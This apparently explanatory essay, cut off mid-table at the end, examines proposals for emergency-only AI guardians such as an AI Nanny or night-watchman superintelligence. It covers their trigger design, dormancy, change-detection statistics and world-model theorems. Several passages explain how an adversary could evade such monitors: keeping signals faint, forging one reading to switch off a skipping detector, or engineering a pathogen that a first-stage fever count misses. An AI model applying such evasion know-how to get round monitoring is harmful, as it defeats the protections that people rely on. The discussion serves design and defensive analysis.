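# Emergency-only AI: what a system that rarely acts must perceive, model and plan while it waits

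## What is an emergency-only AI doing when it does nothing?

An emergency-only AI is an AI system whose job is to intervene in the world only when a rare, severe event is happening or imminent, such as an engineered epidemic, an invasion, or an attempt to build a hostile machine more capable than any government. The idea attracts people who expect advanced technology to give many people the means of mass destruction, but who don't want a machine to run their lives. An AI that rarely acts seems to offer protection with little loss of freedom.

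Small machines of this kind, such as household smoke alarms, are common. Nobody has built one that guards a whole society, and the proposals for it are sketches. They share a difficulty, which is that a guardian that acts once in a decade must correctly determine on all the other days that it should not act. How much must it perceive and understand to do that? Does it plan while it waits, and what can people safely infer from its inactivity? The answers depend on what happens inside the system while it appears idle.

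### Three proposals for a guardian

An early form of the idea is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) described in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to surveillance systems worldwide, and in control of a huge force of robots. Goertzel wanted it to delay the Singularity, when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, until people had worked out what sort of Singularity they wanted. The Nanny would stop the development of technologies that threatened its work, but avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would hand over control within 200 years, a limit Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for a Nanny that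 delays the Singularity forever. The original Nanny also has standing orders to help abolish disease and scarcity, so it is a forerunner of emergency-only AI rather than a clear example.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) describes a system closer to a pure guard. It would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. The term "night watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does nothing else. Neyman's ASI would play this role among countries, preventing invasions, genocide, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that might overpower it. National governments would still handle one-off murders and small disputes. Neyman assumes that developers have already learned to build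 AIs they can trust. The proposal could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering much the same idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to other star systems. The proposal came from a passing remark in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until that year. If one galaxy attacks another, the neighbours may take millions of years to find out and respond, so punishment after the fact is useless. Forethought would therefore put a superintelligent watchman on every probe that leaves the solar system. Each watchman would prevent wasteful races to grab resources, the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale, and acts that might destroy the universe,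 such as triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical vacuum that would spread at the speed of light. Otherwise the inhabitants of each star system could govern themselves however they wished.

Goertzel thought the Nanny's short list of permitted actions would make it much easier to engineer than "Friendly AI", a superhuman system that keeps its goodwill towards humans while it repeatedly rewrites itself to become more intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to the wiki of the forum LessWrong, they held that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel has a point about self-improvement, because a machine with a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence avoids at least part of the problem of keeping its goals through the change. But recognising an emergency is a separate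 problem, because a short list of permitted interventions does not limit what the system has to find out before it acts. Forethought accepts this for its own proposal, and expects fairly extensive surveillance alongside narrow enforcement.

### Doing nothing as a decision

AI researchers describe a system that acts over time by its *policy*, a rule that maps everything the system has observed so far to an action. If o₁, o₂, …, oₜ are the readings up to step t, the policy π gives the action

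aₜ = π(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ).

The possible actions include all interventions, which are actions on the outside world that the system may take only in an emergency, and the *null action*, which is the output "do nothing". An emergency-only AI returns the null action almost every time. But it works out its output again at each step, from a history one reading longer than before, and a different last reading might have led to a different output.

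Take a guardian against pandemics, which will serve as the running example. It takes one reading an hour, and its designers expect one emergency in ten years. Ten years contain 24 × 365 × 10 = 87,600 hours, leap days aside, so the guardian makes 87,600 decisions for one intervention. The other 87,599 come out as the null action. (This counts the whole emergency as a single decision, which is a simplification: a real outbreak would keep the system busy for months.)

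A dead box with a cut cable gives the right output in 87,599 hours out of 87,600, but it protects nobody. Unlike the box, the guardian would have intervened if the readings had pointed to an outbreak. So when the guardian is right to do nothing, and not just by luck, some part of the system must have judged that there is no emergency, or at least that one is too improbable to justify intervening. The part that observes and makes this judgement is the *watcher*.

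Nor is the null action harmless in itself. If an outbreak has begun, each further "do nothing" gives it another hour to spread.

The guardian makes so many decisions that its error rate on each must be very low. An error rate of one in 10,000 over 87,599 quiet hours would produce about nine *false triggers*, interventions with no emergency behind them, for every real one. To have a 99% chance of getting through the decade without any, the guardian could be wrong in only about one quiet hour in 8.7 million. That figure is only a rough guide because it assumes that errors in different hours are independent. They probably would not be, since one faulty data feed can mislead the system for days, and clustered errors would mean fewer separate false alarms. Forethought wants watchmen to be far more reliable still, so that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole of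 the future, is well below one.

Waiting doesn't have to involve deliberation, so "decision" may be too strong a word for it. In a common type of fire sprinkler, a glass bulb of liquid holds the valve shut until heat bursts it. Nothing in the sprinkler computes a null action, but the bulb responds to the room's temperature at every moment, which is how the sprinkler compares the room with the danger point. It can be this simple because the fire's heat reaches it directly, whereas a pandemic has to be inferred from scattered signs. The argument about the null action therefore establishes only that some process must keep comparing the world with the conditions for acting, and how elaborate that process has to be depends on the emergency.

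### The five working parts

The comparison is one piece of a longer chain. An emergency-only AI has five working parts: it senses, updates its estimate of the state of the world, tests its trigger, chooses a response and acts. The *trigger* is the condition, written or learned, on which the system moves from the null action to intervention. In the pandemic guardian the parts would run this often:

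| Part | What it does in the pandemic guardian | Runs in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | takes in hospital, laboratory and sewage data | 87,600 |
| Updating the estimate | revises the probability that a pandemic has begun | 87,600 |
| Testing the trigger | compares that probability with a threshold | 87,600 |
| Choosing a response | selects among warnings, travel closures and vaccine production | 1 |
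| Acting | carries out the selected response | 1 |

An emergency-only AI constantly senses, updates and tests, but rarely chooses or acts. A person outside the system would notice only one of the 262,802 runs in the table.

Much of what a guardian needs to sense is ordinary activity, most of it innocent, though the specifics vary with the threat. Goertzel's Nanny would use surveillance online and in the physical world. Neyman expects preparations for an invasion to be easy to see and bioterrorism to be somewhat trickier, though he guesses that even bioterrorism is not very hard to detect in the end. Forethought's watchmen would plausibly need to monitor every large industrial facility in a star system, and they or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people use their computers.

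A raw reading is seldom conclusive, so the system needs to keep an estimate and revise it. Suppose the pandemic guardian starts the hour with a probability of 1 in 87,600 that a pandemic has just begun, then receives a reading that is 100 times as likely in a pandemic as in normal times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 100, but the probability of a pandemic is still only about 0.1%. A second reading of the same strength, independent of the first, raises it to about 10%, and a third to about 92%. The third reading is no stronger than the first, but it has a much larger effect because the system has kept a record of what came before. Uneventful readings also belong in that record, since each one lowers the estimate a little.

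The trigger then turns a probability into a yes or a no. Let M be the harm that follows if the system does nothing in a real emergency, and F the harm of a false trigger. If intervening would avert all of M, it is worth doing at probability p when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold is F / (F + M). With equal harms the threshold is 50%, and the guardian waits for the third startling reading. If a missed pandemic is nineteen times as bad as a false trigger, the threshold drops to 5% and the guardian intervenes after the second. The two guardians have the same sensors and the same estimate, and differ only in how their designers weighed the two harms.

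For many emergencies, the hard part is defining the trigger. In Neyman's example, Russia is preparing to invade Poland, and his watchman responds before any soldier crosses the border, so the trigger includes a forecast. It also includes a definition of invasion. One reader of Neyman's post asked what the machine should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, which may or may not count as one. Neyman foresaw edge cases and suggested that a panel of humans might rule on them, as courts do, or that the watchman might simulate a panel and follow the agreement its members would reach. With the simulation, checking whether the condition holds could become one of the most demanding computations in the whole system. Testing a single number against a fixed threshold takes little computation, but a designer who wants to reduce "large-scale aggression" to a single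 number has to decide the hard cases in advance.

Once triggered, the system needs to respond in proportion to the event. In the Polish case, Neyman imagines the watchman first telling Russia that it has seen the preparations and that the invasion will fail. It destroys the weapons, without injuring anyone, only if Russia carries on. To choose between these responses, the watchman must predict how Russia will react. Goertzel's inhibition against widely opposed actions would also require the Nanny to estimate what most humans would think of an action they had not yet heard about.

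Whether choosing runs only once in ten years depends on the design. The table assumes a separate trigger that keeps the choosing part idle until it fires. Goertzel's Nanny has no such trigger. Its action selection system picks whatever actions it calculates will best serve its goals, so in a quiet hour it would have compared doing nothing with its other options and chosen to do nothing. An outside observer couldn't tell this machine from one whose choosing part had been idle. Even a guardian with a trigger might prepare and store responses before the trigger fires.

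Acting is the part the public would see, and a builder can separate it from the rest. In one of Neyman's variants, one system decides how to keep the peace, another verifies that the decision is within the watchman's remit, and a third carries it out. All the sensing and interpreting that leads to the decision still has to happen.

### Three senses of dormancy

People who call such a system "dormant" may mean any of three things. *Outward dormancy* means that the system makes no interventions, whatever it computes. *Computational dormancy* means that the system, or a named part of it, is not running. *Lack of means* means that the system is running but has no working way to intervene. Everyday speech blurs the three because a sleeping person is idle, unaware and temporarily helpless all at once, but a machine or institution can easily be in one of these states without being in all three.

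A smoke alarm on a bedroom ceiling only looks dormant. The photoelectric type sends a pulse of light through a small chamber every few seconds and measures how much of it scatters off particles in the air. It may do this for years without making a sound, but its horn is ready the whole time.

In a computer's usual sleep mode, the main processor halts while the memory keeps its contents, and a small circuit stays on to detect a key press, a timer or a network signal. The computer keeps its ability to act, and a second after waking it can send messages or run a machine in a factory. A claim that a system is computationally dormant has to name the dormant part, because here the circuit that wakes the processor is still running. If that circuit responds only to the keyboard, a fire in the room will not wake the computer.

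An unarmed guard watching a wall of security screens is attentive and may have worked out exactly what the burglar will do next, but he lacks the means to stop him. If he has a telephone, however, he can call the police. Whether a system lacks the means to act therefore depends on which ways of acting are counted, and talking has to be one of them. Neyman considers a watchman that countries have refused to give any forces and that keeps the peace by diplomacy. It could not shoot down a missile, but a superintelligence that can speak to heads of state still has many ways to act.

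Two of the three senses imply the third. A system that has stopped entirely is outwardly dormant because it makes no new interventions, although something it set in motion earlier may still be running. A system with no route to the world is outwardly dormant too, because it cannot intervene. But outward dormancy does not imply either of the other two. An onlooker who sees no interventions cannot tell whether the system is off, unable to act, or running at full power and choosing the null action every hour.

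On this scheme, Neyman's night watchman and Forethought's nightwatchmen are at most outwardly dormant, and only if we ignore the other duties the proposals give them between emergencies. Both would watch without a break and hold overwhelming force. Forethought does allow for computational dormancy eventually, once the galaxies have drifted so far apart that a disaster in one can no longer reach another. Its watchmen could then switch themselves off, and people would live without surveillance after that. Forethought concedes that nothing would stop a civilisation from creating suffering on a vast scale inside its own galaxy once the watchmen were off.

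The pandemic guardian could combine all three. Its watcher might read the data every hour, while the part that chooses responses stays off until the trigger fires. Its only connection to the vaccine factories might be a switch controlled by a health official. The guardian could then detect a pandemic in its first week but be unable to start vaccine production until the official closed the switch.

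## Does it have to watch all the time?

The pandemic guardian takes a reading every hour for ten years, 87,600 in all, but only because its designers chose that schedule. Someone who dislikes surveillance, or who pays for the computing, will want to know whether one reading a day or a week would be enough. A branch of statistics called *quickest change detection* deals with this problem by finding the shortest average delay in detecting a change for a given tolerance of false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists the onset of an epidemic among the field's applications, along with machine failures and intrusions into computer networks.

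### Why the latest reading is not enough

Suppose the guardian reduces each hour's data to one number. In normal times the number averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of hours fall between −1 and 1. An outbreak raises the average to 1 without changing the spread. Normal and outbreak numbers overlap heavily, since about one normal hour in six produces a number above 1 by chance.

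The simplest watcher raises an alarm whenever the latest number crosses a fixed line. Walter Shewhart's control charts, an early tool for spotting faults in manufacturing, worked this way. With the line at 3.09, the watcher raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal hours, which comes to about 88 false alarms over 87,599 quiet hours, for one real emergency. Even if the watcher never missed an outbreak, only about 1.1% of its alarms would be genuine. This is the base-rate problem, in which false alarms outnumber true ones because the event is so rare. An official who had already responded to 88 false alarms might ignore the real one.

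The designers could raise the line until false alarms come only once in ten years on average. The line would then be at about 4.24, and only about one hourly reading in 1,640 would cross it during an outbreak. The watcher would take about 68 days to detect the outbreak, because it uses only the latest reading.

### How CUSUM adds up the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead. His rule, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), repeats four steps:

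1. Score the new reading by the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the reading is in an emergency, divided by how probable it is in normal times.
2. Add the score to the total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached a threshold b.

With f₁ for the distribution of readings in an emergency and f₀ for the normal one, the total W changes like this when reading x arrives:

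W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]).

In the guardian's case the score works out as the reading minus 0.5. Six hours might go as follows:

| Hour | Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

None of these readings would have crossed Shewhart's line at 3.09, but together they begin to look suspicious.

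The rule works because the average score is −0.5 in normal times and +0.5 in an outbreak. The total keeps falling back to zero until an outbreak starts, and then it climbs. Without the reset in the third step, ten quiet years would leave the total near −43,800, and it would take another ten years of outbreak to bring it back to zero.

CUSUM is closely related to the Bayesian updating in the previous section. The reading that multiplied the odds by 100 there adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the CUSUM total. If the threshold is 11.4, which gives one false trigger in ten years, three such readings are needed to cross it.

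### What delay costs

Let γ be the mean time between false triggers. In normal times only luck can carry the total up to the threshold, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises. A threshold of ln γ is therefore high enough to keep false triggers at least γ apart on average. Once an emergency begins, the total climbs by some average amount D per reading, so it reaches the threshold after roughly

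detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions. It measures how much information a single reading provides for telling an emergency from normal life. If the distributions are bell curves of the same width with centres δ standard deviations apart, D = δ²/2.

The guardian's designers want γ = 87,600 hours, so ln γ is about 11.4. An outbreak that shifts the readings by one standard deviation has D = 0.5, so the guardian detects it in about 23 hours. Shewhart's method takes 68 days with the same data and the same rate of false alarms. The table gives the delay for fainter outbreaks and for a stricter limit on false triggers.

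| Shift in the readings (standard deviations) | Information per reading, D | Delay, one false trigger in 10 years | Delay, one false trigger in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 23 hours | 27 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.8 days | 4.6 days |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 15 days | 18 days |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 95 days | 114 days |

Making false triggers ten times rarer adds only about a fifth to the delay, but halving the signal quadruples it. The strict standard that a guardian has to meet on false triggers therefore adds little delay, and its designers should worry much more about faint signals.

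The formula is a first-order approximation. It is reliable when false triggers are extremely rare, but it overstates the delay for weak signals. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) derives more accurate formulas for weak signals. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, they give a delay of 9 to 11 days, depending on how many of the smaller terms are included, while the simple formula gives 15. The pattern in the table still holds after this correction.

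If the statistical model is right, even a superintelligence given only the guardian's hourly number could not improve on CUSUM's worst-case delay without causing more false alarms. The worst-case delay is the average delay when the emergency starts at the least convenient moment, after the least helpful run of readings. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, this was the first optimality result for the minimax version of the problem, which judges a detector by its worst case. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any rate of false alarms. Greater intelligence could still help by finding better data, which raises D, or by working out what an outbreak would look like in the existing data.

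### Unfamiliar emergencies and hidden ones

CUSUM's scores depend on knowing what readings look like in an emergency, and nobody has readings from an engineered pandemic. Suppose the designers prepare for a shift of one standard deviation, but the real outbreak causes a shift of only a quarter of that. The average score during the outbreak is then 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the total keeps falling back to zero as if nothing had happened, and the guardian would detect the outbreak only by luck. A CUSUM of this type fails when the real shift is less than half the shift it was designed for.

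Tuning the detector to too small a shift does much less harm. A guardian tuned to a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation needs about 52 hours to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 23 for a guardian tuned correctly. This favours tuning the detector to the faintest emergency worth catching. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes a general version of this approach. Designers specify one family of possible distributions for normal times and another for emergencies, then run CUSUM on a suitable pair, if one exists. Other detectors estimate the size of the shift from the readings as they arrive, or average over many possible shifts.

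A deliberate attacker is harder to deal with. The attacker whom Ramtin and colleagues study knows γ, the detector's tolerance for false alarms, and uses it to choose a shift small enough to be hard to detect. If the shift is around 1/√γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ itself rather than to its logarithm. For the guardian, that means a shift of about one three-hundredth of a standard deviation. Their formula then gives an average delay of more than five and a half years, which is more than half the average time between false alarms.

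How much this matters depends on the emergency. An epidemic that stays that faint has barely infected anybody, and if it grows, it becomes easier to detect. But a slow theft of laboratory materials can stay faint for years and still end in a catastrophe. Ramtin and colleagues also find that when damage grows with the size of the shift multiplied by the time before detection, the attacker does the most harm by staying at about this level. A guardian against patient attackers would need data in which their preparations stand out, because the hourly number provides almost no evidence to accumulate.

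### Skipping the quiet hours

The delays so far assume a reading every hour. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, asked how many readings a detector can skip before the change comes. Their algorithm, DE-CuSum, alters the third step of CUSUM. When the total drops below zero, DE-CuSum keeps the negative value and stops taking readings. It then adds a small fixed amount each hour and resumes readings when the total returns to zero.

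If the guardian's total is 0.3 and a reading of −0.8 arrives, the score is −1.3 and the total falls to −1.0. If the fixed amount is 0.25 an hour, the guardian then skips the next four hours. After a mildly reassuring reading, it would have skipped only an hour or two. Over a long quiet period, the share of hours in which it takes a reading is roughly the fixed amount divided by the sum of the fixed amount and the information per reading. Here that is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third.

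Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated DE-CuSum for a shift of three-quarters of a standard deviation. Skipping half the readings before the change added only a small delay, and skipping three-quarters added about six time steps. They also proved that the extra delay stays below a fixed limit however rare the designers make false alarms. By the simple formula, a guardian would need about 40 hours to detect an outbreak of that size. It could leave its sensors off for three-quarters of the quiet decade and detect the outbreak only about six hours later. If it instead skipped half its readings at random, it would keep missing half of them during the outbreak, and its delay would nearly double. DE-CuSum does most of its skipping in quiet times because readings soon stop looking normal once an emergency begins.

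*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011), by Banerjee and Veeravalli, describes an earlier version that does even better because it assumes the detector knows the chance of an emergency starting in any given hour. The detector tracks the probability that an emergency has already begun, and takes no readings while that probability is below a lower threshold. In the guardian's case, the probability rises by about 1 in 87,600 with each unobserved hour. If the lower threshold is 24 in 87,600, the detector can go about a day without readings after a check that leaves the probability close to zero. Banerjee and Veeravalli report that this method cut the readings before the change by up to 70% while keeping the average delay within 10% of that of a detector that takes every reading.

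These savings depend on assumptions that fit disease data poorly. The readings must be independent, but today's hospital admissions resemble yesterday's. The detector must also be given, in advance, how readings are distributed before and after the change. And the change must last, because an emergency that began and ended while the detector was skipping readings would not affect the total.

One extremely reassuring reading can push the total so far below zero that the detector stays off for months, and an emergency might start the next hour. By Lorden's worst-case measure, the delay of DE-CuSum is infinite unless the designers cap the length of a skip. With a cap, the delay is finite and close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare. The cap matters in practice for a guardian with intelligent opponents, because without it someone who could forge a single reading could turn the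 detector off and then attack.

A skipping guardian's sensors are computationally dormant, in the sense of the previous section, for most of the decade, but the guardian as a whole is not. Its clock must keep running and the total must slowly rise for the sensors ever to be switched back on.

Reading an hour's data late is also different from skipping it. Hospitals keep their records and laboratories can store sewage samples, so the guardian could wake once a day and score all 24 readings together. It would lose no information, and the daily schedule would add less than a day to the delay. Wherever data is already recorded continuously, the system can interpret it only occasionally. This may be little comfort to people who object to the surveillance, since the data about them would exist either way.

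### Letting a model decide when to look

Engineers who design control systems face a similar choice. A controller that keeps a chemical plant or a group of robots near a desired state can save network traffic by sending commands only when they are needed. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), a survey, distinguishes two ways to decide when to send one. In *event-triggered* control, a sensor continuously monitors the system's state, and the controller sends a new command when the state has strayed too far. In *self-triggered* control, the controller takes a measurement, uses a model to compute how long the system can safely go unobserved, and schedules the next measurement accordingly.

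An event-triggered controller is often silent but never stops checking, like a guardian that reads its data every hour and almost always returns the null action. A self-triggered guardian would stop looking between checks, and would need to justify each pause. Suppose a check establishes that no more than 10 people carry a new pathogen, and health services can contain an outbreak of up to 1,000. If infections double every three days, the outbreak takes about 20 days to grow a hundredfold. If they double every day, it takes less than seven. In either case, the longest safe pause is that time minus however long containment measures take to start working.

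The guardian doesn't know which pathogen it will face, so it must plan for the fastest plausible one and look about three times as often as the slower disease requires. Self-triggered controllers in engineering have the same problem. According to *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018), cautious estimates of the safe interval lead them to send more data and change their commands more often than event-triggered controllers do. In return, self-triggered controllers can schedule their work in advance and leave the communication channel free in between.

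Robustness is the bigger concern. *Exploiting isochrony in self-triggered control* (2010) presents self-triggering as an alternative for systems that cannot implement event-triggering, but acknowledges that engineers may prefer event-triggering for its robustness even where both are possible. Between checks, a self-triggered system relies entirely on its model. If a pathogen spread by an unexpected route, the computed interval would be too long, and the guardian would find out only at the next check. So a guardian that checks less often needs to know more about what could happen between checks.

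### A small detector that wakes a large one

Another way to save effort is a *detector cascade*, in which a small detector runs all the time and starts a larger one when it finds something suspicious. In many phones and smart speakers, a low-power program listens for a wake word, such as the assistant's name, and the full speech recogniser starts only after a match. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) suggest the same arrangement for sensor networks. Inexpensive battery-powered sensors could watch a structure for months and trigger more sophisticated, power-hungry ones when a fault appears. They could also watch for seabirds arriving at a nesting site that the birds chose because people stay away from it.

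A cascade can do a lot about the base-rate problem. Imagine that the guardian's first stage is a simple count of fever cases, which flags 1% of quiet hours and 95% of real outbreaks. The second stage is a large AI model that reads hospital notes and genetic sequences. It wrongly confirms 0.1% of the quiet hours it sees, and correctly confirms 99% of the outbreaks. In ten years:

| | Large model runs every hour | Large model runs only when woken |
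|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours the large model examines | 87,599 | 876 |
| False alarms | about 88 | about 0.9 |
| Share of real outbreaks caught | 99% | 94% |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | about 1% | about 50% |

The large model is off for 99% of the decade, and an alarm is far more likely to be real than before. These numbers somewhat overstate the cascade's benefit, because they assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. The first stage passes on the hours that look unusual, such as those in a bad week of influenza, and the large model is more likely to be wrong about those than about an average hour.

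The loss is in the third row. A cascade catches an outbreak only if the first stage flags it and the second confirms it, so the share it catches is

P(first stage flags) × P(second stage confirms, given a flag) = 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

Even a flawless second stage would raise this only to 95%, because it never receives the cases that the first stage misses. A more intelligent large model would not recover those cases, since it is not running when they occur.

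An outbreak lasts for many hours, so if the first stage misses it because of random noise, it can still catch it on a later check. But if a pathogen spreads for weeks before anyone develops a fever, a first stage that counts fevers will miss it on every check during those weeks. The large model might have recognised it in the sequencing data on the first day. Someone engineering a disease who knew about the fever count would have good reason to build such a pathogen.

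The designers have two remedies, and both give up some of the savings. They can make the first stage more sensitive. If it flags 10% of quiet hours, the large model runs ten times as often and, at the same error rate, false alarms rise to about nine per decade. They can also wake the large model at random, say in one hour out of every hundred, so that an attacker can't plan around the checks. This roughly doubles the large model's running time and false alarms, but an outbreak that it could recognise from a single check would then be found in about 100 hours on average, even if the outbreak didn't show up in the fever count.

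### How thin the watch can get

How often the guardian must take readings depends on how fast the emergency develops. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, make this point about robots, which can plan a task slowly but must correct a slipping grip at once. Suppose health officials need to hear about an outbreak within a week, or 168 hours, of its first effect on the data. An outbreak that shifts the readings by one standard deviation takes about 23 readings to detect. The guardian could take one reading every seven hours and still detect it in about 161 hours. That would cut the readings in a decade from 87,600, at one an hour, to about 12,500, and DE-CuSum could cut them further.

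At half a standard deviation it needs 91 readings. With hourly readings the warning comes in just under four days, but with a reading every two hours it comes after seven and a half days, which is too late. At a quarter of a standard deviation, even hourly readings take 9 to 15 days. That leaves no room to skip readings, and the guardian needs more information than its present sensors can supply.

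It can get that information by looking in more places. Information from independent sources adds up, so four hospital systems that each show a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation give D = 4 × 0.031, or 0.125. By the simple formula, that cuts the delay from 15 days to under four. A guardian against faint threats is therefore likely to need broad surveillance, and one with very broad surveillance can look less often. How much less often depends on how long the emergency takes to get out of hand, minus the time needed to gather enough evidence and respond.

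Such a calculation covers one kind of emergency at a time. Neyman's night watchman would guard against invasions as well as bioterrorism. Preparations for an invasion usually take weeks, but a missile can arrive within half an hour of its launch. The watchman's disease sensors could stay off for hours and its large models for much longer, but its missile detection could stay off for a few minutes at most.

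## How much of the world must it understand?

The pandemic guardian that runs CUSUM detects a large enough outbreak within a day, even though neither its running total nor the two bell curves behind its scores represent viruses, hospitals or people. After the alarm sounds, the curves are useless for deciding whether to close the airports.

Several researchers have tried to prove that a system can't do certain jobs well without knowledge of the world. They usually describe this knowledge as a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term for very different things, from video generators to learned simulators. How much we learn from a proof that a guardian must have a world model therefore depends on how the proof defines the term.

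### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) covers anything that responds to disturbances in order to control an outcome. One example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who has to adjust his aim as the bird's angle, the wind and the light vary.

In their mathematics, the system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together fix the outcome z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

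H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero when the same outcome occurs every time and rises as outcomes become harder to predict. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

For the proof, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it was not optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can always use one of them without doing worse. This gives a fixed rule h that assigns one response to each state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

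Such a rule is much less than most people mean by a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it could give the same response to every state. The dead box with the cut cable does this, and it qualifies as a model of the world under the theorem if no other response would make outcomes more predictable. Low entropy is also a strange standard for a guardian, because outcomes have zero entropy when every outbreak infects everybody.

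Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models even by their definition, and described these as unnecessarily complex. Their paper's title omits this concession, and Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called it perhaps the most misleading title he had seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model. If so, the theorem is not evidence that a guardian needs an internal model.

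Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) repair the theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They define a set of good states, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C, and call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable start, it keeps the state inside that set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensor readings arrive. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem has to allow trivial beliefs because artificial life researchers have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. The theorem is sound, but it sets no minimum on what a guardian has to know.

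### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a harder test. They ask whether someone could work out how an agent's environment behaves just by watching the agent's choices.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For every combination of s, a and s′, there is a fixed probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error.

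Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of sub-goals, and each sub-goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the *depth*, n. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

Competence is measured by a *failure rate*, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

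|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. To find the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the experimenter describes two goals and lets the agent choose one. Both involve repeatedly going to s and taking action a, N times in all. The first goal is to land in s′ at most k times, and the second is to land there more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen.

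The second goal is easier when k is small. As the experimenter raises k, the first becomes more attractive, and at some point the agent switches to it. An ideal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to N × P, so dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of P. If P is 0.3 and N is 50, the agent switches at about 15, and 15/50 is 0.3. A less competent agent may switch early or late, but δ limits how far off it can be. Each try takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so a goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1, or 101 for 50 tries.

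The method requires neither access to the agent's internals nor knowledge of its training. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but the theorem does not establish whether the agent uses that information to plan.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still worked well on average.

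The experiment shows that the method can recover an agent's model from its behaviour alone, even when the agent is somewhat incompetent. It doesn't show that a model forms in an agent whose designers never built one in, because each agent tested had learned an explicit model from its data and used it to choose its actions. Support for that claim has to come from the proof.

### Rare events and the error bound

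The bound depends on the probability P, and this dependence matters a great deal for a guardian. The example agent has a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1. The last column gives the depth at which the bound would fall to half of P, which would still make for a rough estimate.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 101 | Error relative to the probability | Depth needed for an error of half the probability |
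|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 times | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.45 times | 81 |
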